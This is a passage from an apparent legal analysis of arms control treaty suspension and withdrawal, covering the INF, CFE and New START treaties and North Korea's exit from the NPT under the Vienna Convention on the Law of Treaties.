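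The risk of a lawsuit may have made Article XV more attractive than termination for breach. According to Galbraith, the prevailing American view is that a president may leave a treaty without returning to the Senate if the exit complies with international law, though the Supreme Court has never settled the point. Article XV required only six months' notice and a short statement of reasons. To defend a termination for breach, government lawyers would have had to prove the breach from secret intelligence and explain how many parties the treaty had. These legal considerations do not explain why the administration wanted to leave the treaty rather than only suspend it.

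China better explains the withdrawal. It had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal, and the White House noted in a fact sheet on the February notices that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 such missiles. The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019) argues that the view that the treaty held the United States back, especially against China, had "eventually prevailed" in the administration. On 3 August, one day after the treaty ended, Esper said that he wanted to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Asia quickly, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by NDTV.

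Officials denied this motive during the notice period. Two of them told reporters on 1 February that the withdrawal "really doesn't have anything to do with China". Five days later, Thompson said in the U.S. State Department's *Online Press Briefing with U/S Thompson on INF* (2019) that the decision was "clearly about Russia". These denials are hard to reconcile with what Trump said before the notice and what Esper said after it. But this inconsistency does not show that the Russian violation was a pretext. Two administrations had complained of the violation for years, and the United States could have had more than one reason to leave.

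Anderson argued in October 2018 that even concern about China did not favour withdrawal. If the aim was to bring China into a new treaty, the United States could threaten to build missiles just as well under a suspension. He was right about bargaining, but withdrawal was safer for a government that wanted a permanent missile force in Asia. A suspension for breach lasts only as long as the breach, so Russia could have ended it by destroying its missiles, and the ban would then have bound the United States again but not China. Such a force would also have been awkward to reconcile with the duty not to obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption.

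The February notice gave Russia a chance to save the treaty by destroying the missile, which is some evidence that the administration would have accepted an outcome that left China unconstrained. But the offer carried little risk, since Huntsman had already said that nobody expected Russia to accept it.

Naming China in the notice would have been lawful. Anderson thought the Chinese arsenal could plausibly count as an extraordinary event under Article XV, and no tribunal had the power to rule otherwise. But European governments had backed the accusation against Russia and had no comparable interest in missiles for Asia, so a notice that cited only Russian cheating was easier for them to support.

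Allied pressure therefore changed how the United States left more than whether it left. The allies got the sixty days, and NATO gave Washington a united statement that Russia was in breach. By mid-February NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, was saying that every ally fully supported the withdrawal. Merkel called it "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations, but complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe and that "we are left sitting there".

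### What suspension added to the six months' notice

The suspension, if lawful, allowed the United States to produce and flight-test banned missiles from 2 February instead of observing the ban until 2 August. Thompson told journalists that the Pentagon would now begin research and development that it had held back while complying with the treaty. That somewhat overstated the change, because the Pentagon had been doing permitted research since late 2017. The change was that it could now manufacture missiles and launchers and flight-test the missiles.

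The United States did not flight-test missiles banned by the treaty during the suspension, although it was free to do so. In March Pentagon officials said that they would carry out a test once the treaty was no longer in force, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*. On 18 August, sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it flew more than 500 km. Engineers can hardly have prepared the test in sixteen days, so they probably relied on the suspension for some of the work on the launcher. Esper nevertheless said in August that the missile programmes were in their early stages.

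The United States thus gained perhaps a few months of preparation. In exchange, by Xiouri's reasoning, the suspension gave Russia six months in which it could produce and deploy more 9M729 missiles without violating any duty toward the United States. If the US claim of a Russian breach had turned out to be wrong, the United States would have had to answer for some early manufacturing but, because it held back its tests, not for flying a banned missile while the treaty was in force.

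The August test helped Russia's propaganda. Dahlgren notes in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (2019) that the missile was fired from a Mk-41 launcher. Russia's complaint about the American site in Romania centred on this type of launcher. The test showed that some version of it could fire Tomahawks from land, but not that the ones in Romania could.

Neither the sixty days nor the six months produced any new examination of the evidence. After the Geneva meeting in January, Thompson said that the two sides had no plans for another. Anderson had suggested suspending only the bans on weapons and keeping the treaty's commission and notification duties in operation, which Article 60 would have allowed. The United States instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, with no such exception. Under the terms of the suspension, it no longer had to attend a commission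 meeting at Russia's request and could no longer insist that Russia attend one. Aljahani suggests that the United States could have proved its case through the treaty's inspections, but the right to inspect had lapsed in 2001.

Russia said in February 2019 that it would deploy new missiles of the range the treaty banned only where the United States did so first, although the United States said Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. On 2 August that year, Russia said it had asked the United States for a moratorium on deploying such missiles in Europe, according to NTD's *US Formally Withdraws From Missile Treaty With Russia*. In August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

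## Suspension without withdrawal: the CFE and New START treaties

The INF Treaty ended six months after the United States suspended it, because the United States gave notice of withdrawal at the same time. Without a withdrawal, a suspension can last much longer. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 2007 and did not withdraw until 2023. In February 2023 it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it was still a party when that treaty expired three years later.

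### Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty

NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It limited the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy conventional weapons that each side could keep in Europe, and required inspections and regular data exchanges. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the parties agreed in 1999 to replace the limits on blocs with limits on individual countries. This Adaptation Agreement never entered into force because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova (Hollis 2007, *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*).

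Russia called an extraordinary conference of the parties in Vienna in June 2007. NATO (2007) reported that 25 of the 30 parties supported the alliance's proposals there, but the conference ended without agreement. On 14 July President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty from 12 December. Russia gave six reasons, including the enlargement of NATO, the unratified Adaptation Agreement, American forces in Bulgaria and Romania, and the absence of the Baltic states from the treaty. JURIST's *Russia suspends participation in Europe arms treaty* (2007) linked the decision to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, which were not among Russia's six reasons.

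Russia did not claim a material breach in any of its six reasons. The closest was its complaint that NATO states had failed to ratify the new agreement promptly, but their promise to do so was a political commitment, not a duty under the CFE Treaty. Russia relied instead on the treaty's supreme interests clause, which allows a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice but does not mention suspension. In a note of July 2008, Russia argued that a right to withdraw from a treaty includes a right to suspend it, on the maxim that the greater includes the lesser.

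Several parties had already objected to Russia's suspension. The Dutch government, the CFE's depositary, records their objections in Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The United States and Canada said that neither the treaty nor customary law allowed the suspension, and that Russia's obligations continued. Britain and Turkey reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

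Hollis saw arguments on both sides of whether a right to withdraw implies a right to suspend. Suspending a treaty damages it less than withdrawing, so a legal system that values stable treaties has reason to allow suspension. But the Vienna Convention covers withdrawal and suspension in separate articles, and nothing in it suggests that one right implies the other. The objectors had the better case because Article 42 limits suspension to grounds in the treaty or the Convention. The customary rules Russia invoked in its note don't apply here, since they govern only questions the Convention leaves open.

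Suspension was also probably no milder than withdrawal. A state that withdraws loses its seat in the treaty's commission and its right to other parties' data. Russia kept its seat in the CFE's Joint Consultative Group. Because the NATO states regarded the treaty as still in force, they kept sending Russia data for almost four years, while it sent none and refused their inspectors.

Russia may have had a domestic reason for choosing suspension. Hollis points out that a 1995 Russian law let the president suspend certain treaties in urgent cases but not terminate them. Suspension also left room to bargain. Russia named its terms for returning to the treaty, including that the Adaptation Agreement take effect by July 2008.

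### The response of November 2011

The NATO states spent those four years looking for a diplomatic solution, according to VOA's *US to Stop Providing Russia Data Under CFE Treaty* (2011). On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop sending Russia data and notifications and stop accepting Russian inspections. Verdragenbank lists sixteen states, all NATO members, that made such statements in the Joint Consultative Group that day. Moldova, which is not in NATO, followed in December.

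These states continued to perform all their obligations toward the other parties. The United States and Britain said expressly in their notes that these obligations included the limits on weapons, which no state could exceed with respect to Russia alone.

The notes did not mention Article 60, although NATO had said in 2007 that data exchange and inspections went "to the core" of the treaty's role in providing transparency, which supports the argument that those provisions were essential. The wording of the notes fits countermeasures better than Article 60. The measures were to last only as long as Russia failed to perform its obligations, Britain hoped they would encourage Russia to return, and the United States later called its own measures "lawful countermeasures".

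They did not bring Russia back. Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, described the American decision as a response to Russia's suspension. He traced that suspension to NATO's failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, and that failure to earlier disputes. In March 2015 Russia also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group and declared its suspension complete (The Moscow Times' *Russia Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2015)).

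### Russia leaves and the allies suspend

On 9 June 2023 Russia finally gave notice of withdrawal under the supreme interests clause. Its reasons were much the same as in 2007, with Finland's entry into NATO as the "last straw". The withdrawal took effect on 7 November.

That day NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". Russia was no longer a party, so the allies were suspending the treaty among themselves and toward the other remaining parties. Article 60 fitted this badly because they were not accusing one another of a breach. Most relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. National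 Security Adviser Jake Sullivan argued that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine together met this test (Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*).

The war is the stronger half of that argument. The treaty existed to prevent a full-scale invasion of one party by another, and it is hard to imagine the signatories of 1990 accepting limits on their own forces if they had expected one. Russia's withdrawal is the weaker half because the treaty's withdrawal clause shows that the parties foresaw that one of them might leave. Russia had also ignored the treaty's limits since 2007 while the allies observed them, so its formal exit changed the allies' military position very little.

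The allies' notices also show how loosely states treat the three months' notice in Article 65. Portugal followed the article exactly. It notified the other parties, waited three months, recorded that nobody had objected, and suspended the treaty on 29 February 2024. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands gave thirty days' notice. Italy gave nine days, and Bulgaria one, citing special urgency. In June 2024, Poland announced a suspension that had begun in May. All of these states except the United States and France are parties to the Convention. This practice is further evidence against treating the three months as a customary minimum.

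Germany, Denmark and Iceland gave 150 days' notice, the period the treaty requires for withdrawal, and cited extraordinary events, which Germany said had harmed its "supreme interests". All three also relied on changed circumstances, but their notices came close to the method that NATO governments had rejected when Russia used it.

Several allies, including the United States and France, said they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could operate again if circumstances changed. In the meantime, they stopped observing the weapons limits they had kept since 2007. Sullivan said the limits had affected planning, deployments and exercises.

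Only Belarus used Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. In October 2023 it suspended the CFE Treaty toward Poland and the Czech Republic, and Poland objected a month later under Article 65. If the dispute remained unresolved, either Belarus or Poland could have requested conciliation from November 2024. By then both had suspended the whole treaty, Belarus again citing Article 60 and Poland citing Article 62, so conciliation could have preserved little of it.

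### New START and the finding of January 2023

New START entered into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side could carry out up to eighteen inspections a year. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and met at least twice a year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the American Journal of International Law.

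The two countries had agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission four days before it was due to start, blaming the state of relations with Washington.

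In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty in both respects. The exemption was meant for specific problems at specific sites, and Russia had named none. Russia had also failed to hold the cancelled meeting within the 45 days the treaty allowed. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the weapons limits, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) notes that the department made no finding of a material breach of them. Russia could correct both violations by readmitting inspectors and attending a meeting.

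### Russia's two grounds for suspension

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START but not withdrawing from it. Parliament passed the suspension law the next day, and Putin signed it on 28 February, the same day Russia notified the United States. The law let the president decide when to resume participation (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia’s participation in New START treaty* (2023)).

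New START has a supreme interests clause and, like the CFE Treaty, no provision for suspension. Russia did not repeat its argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. The Russian Foreign Ministry's statement of 21 February, *Russia Suspends START Treaty*, gave two grounds that correspond to Articles 62 and 60, though it cited neither. It said that American policy aimed to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble, and that this amounted to "a fundamental change of circumstances". It also concluded that the United States was in "material breach".

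Russia's claim of changed circumstances was weak. Hostility made inspections less welcome to Russia but did not change its obligation to accept eighteen a year. Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation it owes the other party. Much of the change Russia complained of was the Western response to its invasion of Ukraine, and the invasion violated duties Russia owed every UN member, including the United States. The NATO states did not face this difficulty when they cited changed circumstances to suspend the CFE Treaty nine months later.

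The claim of material breach was more serious. Russia said that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the count by renaming them or by declaring them converted to non-nuclear use without letting Russia reliably check the conversions. The disputed conversions involved submarine missile tubes and B-52H bombers. The limits were clearly essential to the treaty. In March 2023 the United States counted 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit, so if Russia was right about even one of the removed weapons, the United States was over it.

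The United States answered that the converted weapons could not deliver nuclear arms, that it had shown them to Russia as the treaty required, and that Russia was free to inspect them. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the two sides had also agreed on additional voluntary measures to settle the complaint about submarines. Russia complained that it could not verify the conversions, but it had sent no inspectors since the pandemic pause and had cancelled the meeting where it could have raised the matter. The American visa rules might have excused the lack of inspections, but they did not excuse cancelling the meeting.

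Russia had also probably lost the right to use this complaint as a ground for suspension. It described the violation as long-standing in its statement, yet it had agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. That looks like the express agreement that, under Article 45, defeats such a claim. The foreign ministry was still affirming its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty on 8 February 2023, thirteen days before Putin's speech.

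### What each side kept

Russia said it would observe the treaty's numerical limits until 2026 and keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped everything else. The foreign ministry also asked Washington not to take steps that might hinder the treaty's resumption, a request close to the duty in Article 72.

On 14 March the United States replied in a diplomatic note that the suspension was legally invalid, that Russia remained bound, and that each further failure to perform would be another violation. It did not suspend the treaty in return. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States withheld its data update on 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send one. From 1 June it also withheld notifications, revoked the visas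 of Russian inspectors, and declined to share telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. It told Russia about these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied.

The treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry only after agreeing on a number of launches. They had not agreed, so the United States did not have to provide any, and withholding it was not, strictly speaking, a countermeasure. The United States kept to the numerical limits and continued to send notices of launches and major exercises under older agreements. In May it also published its total numbers of weapons, a small part of the data it was withholding.

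Countermeasures, unlike the 2019 INF suspension, were consistent with insisting that Russia was still bound. They were also legally safe, because the United States could withhold data in response if Russia's suspension was invalid. If it was valid, it released both sides, so the United States did not owe the data.

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, and the lawyer Marshall Brown argued that Russia's suspension was not an extraordinary event that jeopardised American supreme interests, and so gave no reason to withdraw. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called this "curious", since the Obama administration had urged the Senate in 2010 to approve the treaty quickly, arguing that going without inspections was dangerous. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because withdrawal would not have restored inspections and would have released Russia from limits that American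 intelligence believed it was observing.

### A possible violation nobody could check

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines but are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile. Under the treaty, American inspectors could choose a missile at a Russian base and count its warheads, up to ten times a year.

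The loss of inspections and data soon made American findings less certain. For 2022 the State Department still assessed that Russia had not engaged in significant activity above the limits. For 2024 it could no longer say whether Russia had complied. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the department expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but judged that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to observe the limits, and declined to discuss the American concern.

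The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, but called them "uniquely valuable" for settling the question. Without them, the United States could neither confirm nor rule out a suspected violation of the treaty's central obligation. The phrase "may have exceeded" was too uncertain to support a claim under Article 60. The violations the United States could prove were the refusals of inspections, data and meetings, which it could establish without intelligence.

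### Expiry without a replacement

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired. President Donald Trump told a reporter the proposal sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes.

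The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) repeated both of Russia's grounds for the suspension, described Russia's observance of the limits since 2023 as voluntary, and said that neither side now had any obligations under the treaty. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. No court or conciliator had considered whether the suspension was valid.

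| Step | Inspections | Data and notifications | Commission meetings | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE, December 2007: Russia suspends | Russia refuses them | Russia stops sending them | Russia still attends | Russia drops them; NATO states keep them |
| CFE, November 2011: NATO states respond | Closed to Russia only | Withheld from Russia only | Russia still attends | NATO states keep them |
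| CFE, March 2015: Russia completes its suspension | No change | No change | Russia stops attending | No change |
| CFE, from November 2023: Russia leaves, NATO states suspend | Duty suspended | Duty suspended | Duty suspended | NATO states suspend them |
| New START, August to November 2022 | Russia refuses them | Both sides continue | Russia cancels | Both sides keep them |
| New START, February 2023: Russia suspends | Russia still refuses | Russia keeps only launch notices | Russia refuses | Russia keeps them, as a voluntary policy |
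| New START, March to June 2023: US countermeasures | US bars Russian inspectors | US keeps only launch and exercise notices | US remains willing to meet | US keeps them |
| New START, February 2026: expiry | Duty ends | Duty ends | Duty ends | No binding limits |

### Can a suspension last indefinitely?

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty lasted almost sixteen years, and its suspension of New START lasted until the treaty ended. In *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post on the Fordham International Law Journal's blog, Caroline Zisette argues that such cases expose a gap in the law. The Vienna Convention does not say how long a suspension may last, or whether it may cover the obligations on which the whole treaty depends. Zisette recommends clearer limits on both, and measures to keep basic verification going during a dispute.

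The American reply to Russia in 2023 implies that there was no such gap for New START. An invalid suspension has no legal effect, so there is no need to ask how long it may last. Russia violated the treaty each time it turned away an inspector or missed a data deadline, and the State Department's annual reports listed the violations one by one. This is the better reading of the law, because Russia's grounds for suspension were poor.

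The Convention also restricts valid suspensions more than Zisette acknowledges. A suspension needs a ground, and should end when the ground does. During a suspension, Article 72 bars states from obstructing the treaty's resumption. Hollis found that the committee that settled the article's wording thought it ruled out acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. On that reading, a state that has suspended an arms treaty may not build so many weapons that a return to the limits becomes unrealistic. Hollis also recognised a problem with reading the duty broadly, since a suspension that left a state bound by the limits would hardly be a suspension.

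The American argument achieved little in practice. It preserved the claim against Russia, guarded against any suggestion that the United States had acquiesced, and justified the countermeasures, but it did not get any inspectors into Russia. Zisette's proposals would have the same weakness if they were only general rules, since a state that suspends a treaty on bad grounds is unlikely to observe a time limit. They would be more useful as terms of a particular treaty, which could, for instance, require inspections to continue while the parties argued about a breach.

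The allies' suspension of the CFE Treaty shows the gap that Zisette describes more clearly. The suspension has a plausible legal ground but no end date, and the circumstances that justify it could last for decades. The treaty was written to balance the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. After Kazakhstan gave notice of its own suspension in December 2025, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine were the only parties that had not suspended it.

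## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: withdrawal by the accused state

Whereas the accuser left the treaty in the INF dispute, North Korea was the accused state when it announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), first in 1993 and again in 2003. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, calls the 2003 exit the first use of a supreme interests clause to leave a modern multilateral arms control treaty. The United States had used a similar clause to leave the ABM Treaty a year earlier, but Ahlström notes that North Korea had already violated the NPT when it left.

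### What Article X added to the 1963 clause

The American and Soviet drafters of the NPT copied the withdrawal clause of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, including its three months' notice, and made two additions. Under Article X, a departing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and its notice must include "a statement of the extraordinary events" that it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, called the additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal action" (quoted in Nielsen and Simpson, 2004, *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*).

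The original British and American draft of the 1963 test ban would have allowed a state that wanted to leave to call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). The negotiators dropped this idea, and the NPT's requirement to notify the Security Council partly made up for it. George Bunn had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

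Brazil unsuccessfully opposed giving the Security Council any part in withdrawals. It argued that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to help run treaties, and that some of its members might not belong to the NPT. The American delegate answered that a withdrawal could itself affect international peace, so the Council ought to discuss it. Romania tried and failed to delete the requirement that a withdrawing state give its reasons, which Romania thought were a matter for that state's government alone.

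The drafters did not try to list the events that would justify withdrawal. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on another party violating the treaty or one state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to count as grounds, and Nigeria proposed including a neighbour's refusal to join if it threatened the regional balance of power. Dean Rusk mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. His examples suited West Germany and Italy, which did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever without knowing whether NATO would last.

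In nearly all these cases, a state would withdraw because of something others had done. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators gave little thought to withdrawal without such a cause. Article X therefore has no special rule for a state that withdraws while under investigation.

### The inspectors' request and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. IAEA inspectors then visited its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium from used reactor fuel than it had declared. Plutonium can serve as the explosive material in a nuclear weapon. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which would take its inspectors beyond the sites North Korea had opened, but North Korea refused. On 25 February the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, backed the inspectors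 and gave North Korea a month to comply.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. It cited Team Spirit, a military exercise that the United States and South Korea were holding in the South, and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality".

The treaty still bound North Korea for three months, but the country kept the disputed sites closed. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. It was enough that North Korea had refused access, which left the agency unable to verify that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Board did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about South Africa's refusal to report on Namibia. The Board's finding also carried more weight than the American findings about the Krasnoyarsk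 radar or the 9M729 missile, because the treaty gave inspections to an outside agency rather than leaving them to the accuser.

On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to admit the inspectors and reconsider its withdrawal. China abstained. North Korea did not comply, and the Council took no further action. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that China wanted the United States to negotiate with North Korea and would not rule out vetoing a stronger resolution.

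The United States did negotiate. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was to take effect, North Korea announced its suspension. The dispute over inspections continued, and in June 1994 President Bill Clinton was considering military action when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to talk. The Agreed Framework that followed in October restrained North Korea's production of plutonium.

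### One day's notice

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", to take effect the next day. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

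The argument is weak. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention pausing one. Bunn and Timerbaev also point out that the three months' notice required by Article X gives the Security Council's members time to consult, find out what the withdrawal would mean, and negotiate a resolution. If a state could pause its notice with one day left, it could later withdraw whenever it chose and give the other parties only one day's warning.

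North Korea's reasons for withdrawing also did not fit its timetable. In 2003 it complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. If it was completing its 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then, which were a military exercise and the conduct of inspectors. It could rely on Bush's threats only by giving a new notice and waiting another three months.

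### Was the exit valid?

Even if the one-day theory is wrong, North Korea still left the treaty when the three-month notice period ended. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, whom Joyner quotes with approval, dates the withdrawal to 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement.

In Asada's view, the withdrawal was not void just because some parties never received the notice or because North Korea had not fully spelled out the extraordinary events. Those were breaches of procedural duties, for which it might in theory owe reparation. Asada compares these duties to a state's duty to report to the Security Council when it uses force in self-defence. States usually ignore that duty without losing the right to defend themselves.

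The comparison is not exact. A state that reports its self-defence describes something it has already done, whereas a state withdraws by giving notice. Still, North Korea informed the Security Council and announced its decision publicly, and it would be strange if failing to send a few letters kept it in the treaty indefinitely.

Bunn and Timerbaev object mainly to North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. The joint military exercise was hardly extraordinary, since the United States and South Korea had held many like it. It also did not involve nuclear weapons, since the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also think the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. This goes too far, because the NPT itself requires inspections, but it is harder to see how biased inspectors could have jeopardised North Korea's supreme interests.

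If Article X is self-judging, as its wording suggests, weak reasons do not invalidate a withdrawal unless the state gave them in bad faith. North Korea was most vulnerable to the charge of bad faith. It submitted its first notice during the month it had been given to open the disputed sites, which looks very much like leaving to avoid an inspection. Joyner reads good faith as ruling out pretexts, yet accepts the withdrawal as effective without examining North Korea's motives.

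North Korea's withdrawal probably took effect in April 2003. Proof of bad faith might change that conclusion, but no body with authority to decide the question has ruled on it.

### Why the parties never settled it

The other parties had reasons to avoid deciding whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Recognising it would have meant accepting that a state could violate the treaty, leave it and then build nuclear weapons. If they had insisted that North Korea was still a party, the treaty would have had a nuclear-armed member that its terms did not allow, and governments trying to negotiate with North Korea would have had another dispute to manage. At a preparatory meeting in the spring of 2003, the chair took charge of North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to debate whether to display it. The conferences that review the treaty every five years work by consensus, so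 a few states can block a decision either way.

Official statements on North Korea's status have remained vague or contradictory. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies that included Russia, urged North Korea to "return to full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it was still a party. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, published during the 2026 review conference, the other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties at 191, a total that includes North Korea.

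No state tried to resolve the matter by claiming a material breach. Article 60 would have released other states from their own promises, but North Korea's neighbours wanted it to give up nuclear weapons and were not seeking permission to build their own.

### What the Security Council did

In February 2003 the IAEA's Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order. That August they joined the United States, Japan and the two Koreas in the Six-Party Talks.

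The Council acted only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In Resolution 1718 it imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. That demand left open whether the withdrawal had taken effect, but the Council also demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, which suggests that it had.

In a third and more important provision, the Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with the obligations that apply to parties to the NPT. The order binds North Korea as a member of the UN, whether or not it is still a party to the treaty. Its status under Article X has since had little effect on its legal obligations, though North Korea has not obeyed the order.

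The resolution also helps answer a question that Article X leaves open, whether the Security Council can block a withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev believe that the Council may delay, prevent or attach conditions to a withdrawal that threatens the peace. Nielsen and Simpson think that it may judge a state's reasons for leaving but may not veto its departure. Nielsen and Simpson are right about the treaty, which requires only that the Council receive the notice, but the Council also has wide powers under the UN Charter, as Bunn and Timerbaev argue. In 2006 it used those powers to impose much the same duties on North Korea as the treaty had, without annulling the withdrawal. This required nine of its fifteen votes and no veto.

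Ahlström noted in 2004 that neither the United States nor North Korea had suffered for leaving an arms control treaty, and warned that this might make it easier for other states to leave. The later sanctions on North Korea only partly address this concern, because the Security Council imposed them more than three years after the withdrawal and in response to its nuclear test, not the withdrawal.

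### Answering for earlier breaches

Under the principle in Article 70 that leaving a treaty does not cancel earlier liabilities, North Korea remains answerable for shutting out the inspectors in 1993 and for any work on weapons until its withdrawal took effect. The principle does not cover what North Korea did after that, so its 2006 nuclear test violated the NPT only if it was still a party.

In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that the Security Council hold departing states responsible for earlier violations. The panel also wanted every notice of withdrawal to prompt an immediate check of the state's compliance with the treaty, ordered by the Council if necessary. Japan and the United States asked the 2005 review conference to affirm this responsibility, but the conference reached no substantive agreement.

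In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the NPT it committed before withdrawing, and undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. The 2010 review conference was more cautious. Its final document noted that many states held this view, and that states disagreed about how other rules of international law affected the right to withdraw. None of the 64 actions in the plan the conference agreed on dealt with withdrawal.

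The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) described the principle as customary law. The group, which now has eleven members, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, asked the parties to agree on principles for using Article X. The parties have found it harder to agree on what else a departing state should owe.

### Proposals to tighten Article X

A safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A state could therefore import a reactor for peaceful purposes, leave the treaty, and use the reactor to make plutonium with no inspectors present. Before the 2005 conference, the European Union proposed that nuclear material and facilities developed for peaceful use should remain under safeguards after a state withdraws. The state would also have to stop using any nuclear items it had acquired from abroad, and inspectors would supervise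 the dismantling or return of those items. The Vienna Group of Ten repeated the proposal for continued safeguards in 2024.

The case for these rules is strong, since a state obtains nuclear technology partly by promising to use it peacefully. However, the rules would have done little about North Korea. The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's research reactor in 1964, before the NPT existed. North Korea later learned to mine and refine its own uranium and built its own reactors and separation plant, so there was little to send back. The rule on continued safeguards would have covered the home-built plants, but inspectors would have needed access, and North Korea had just expelled them.

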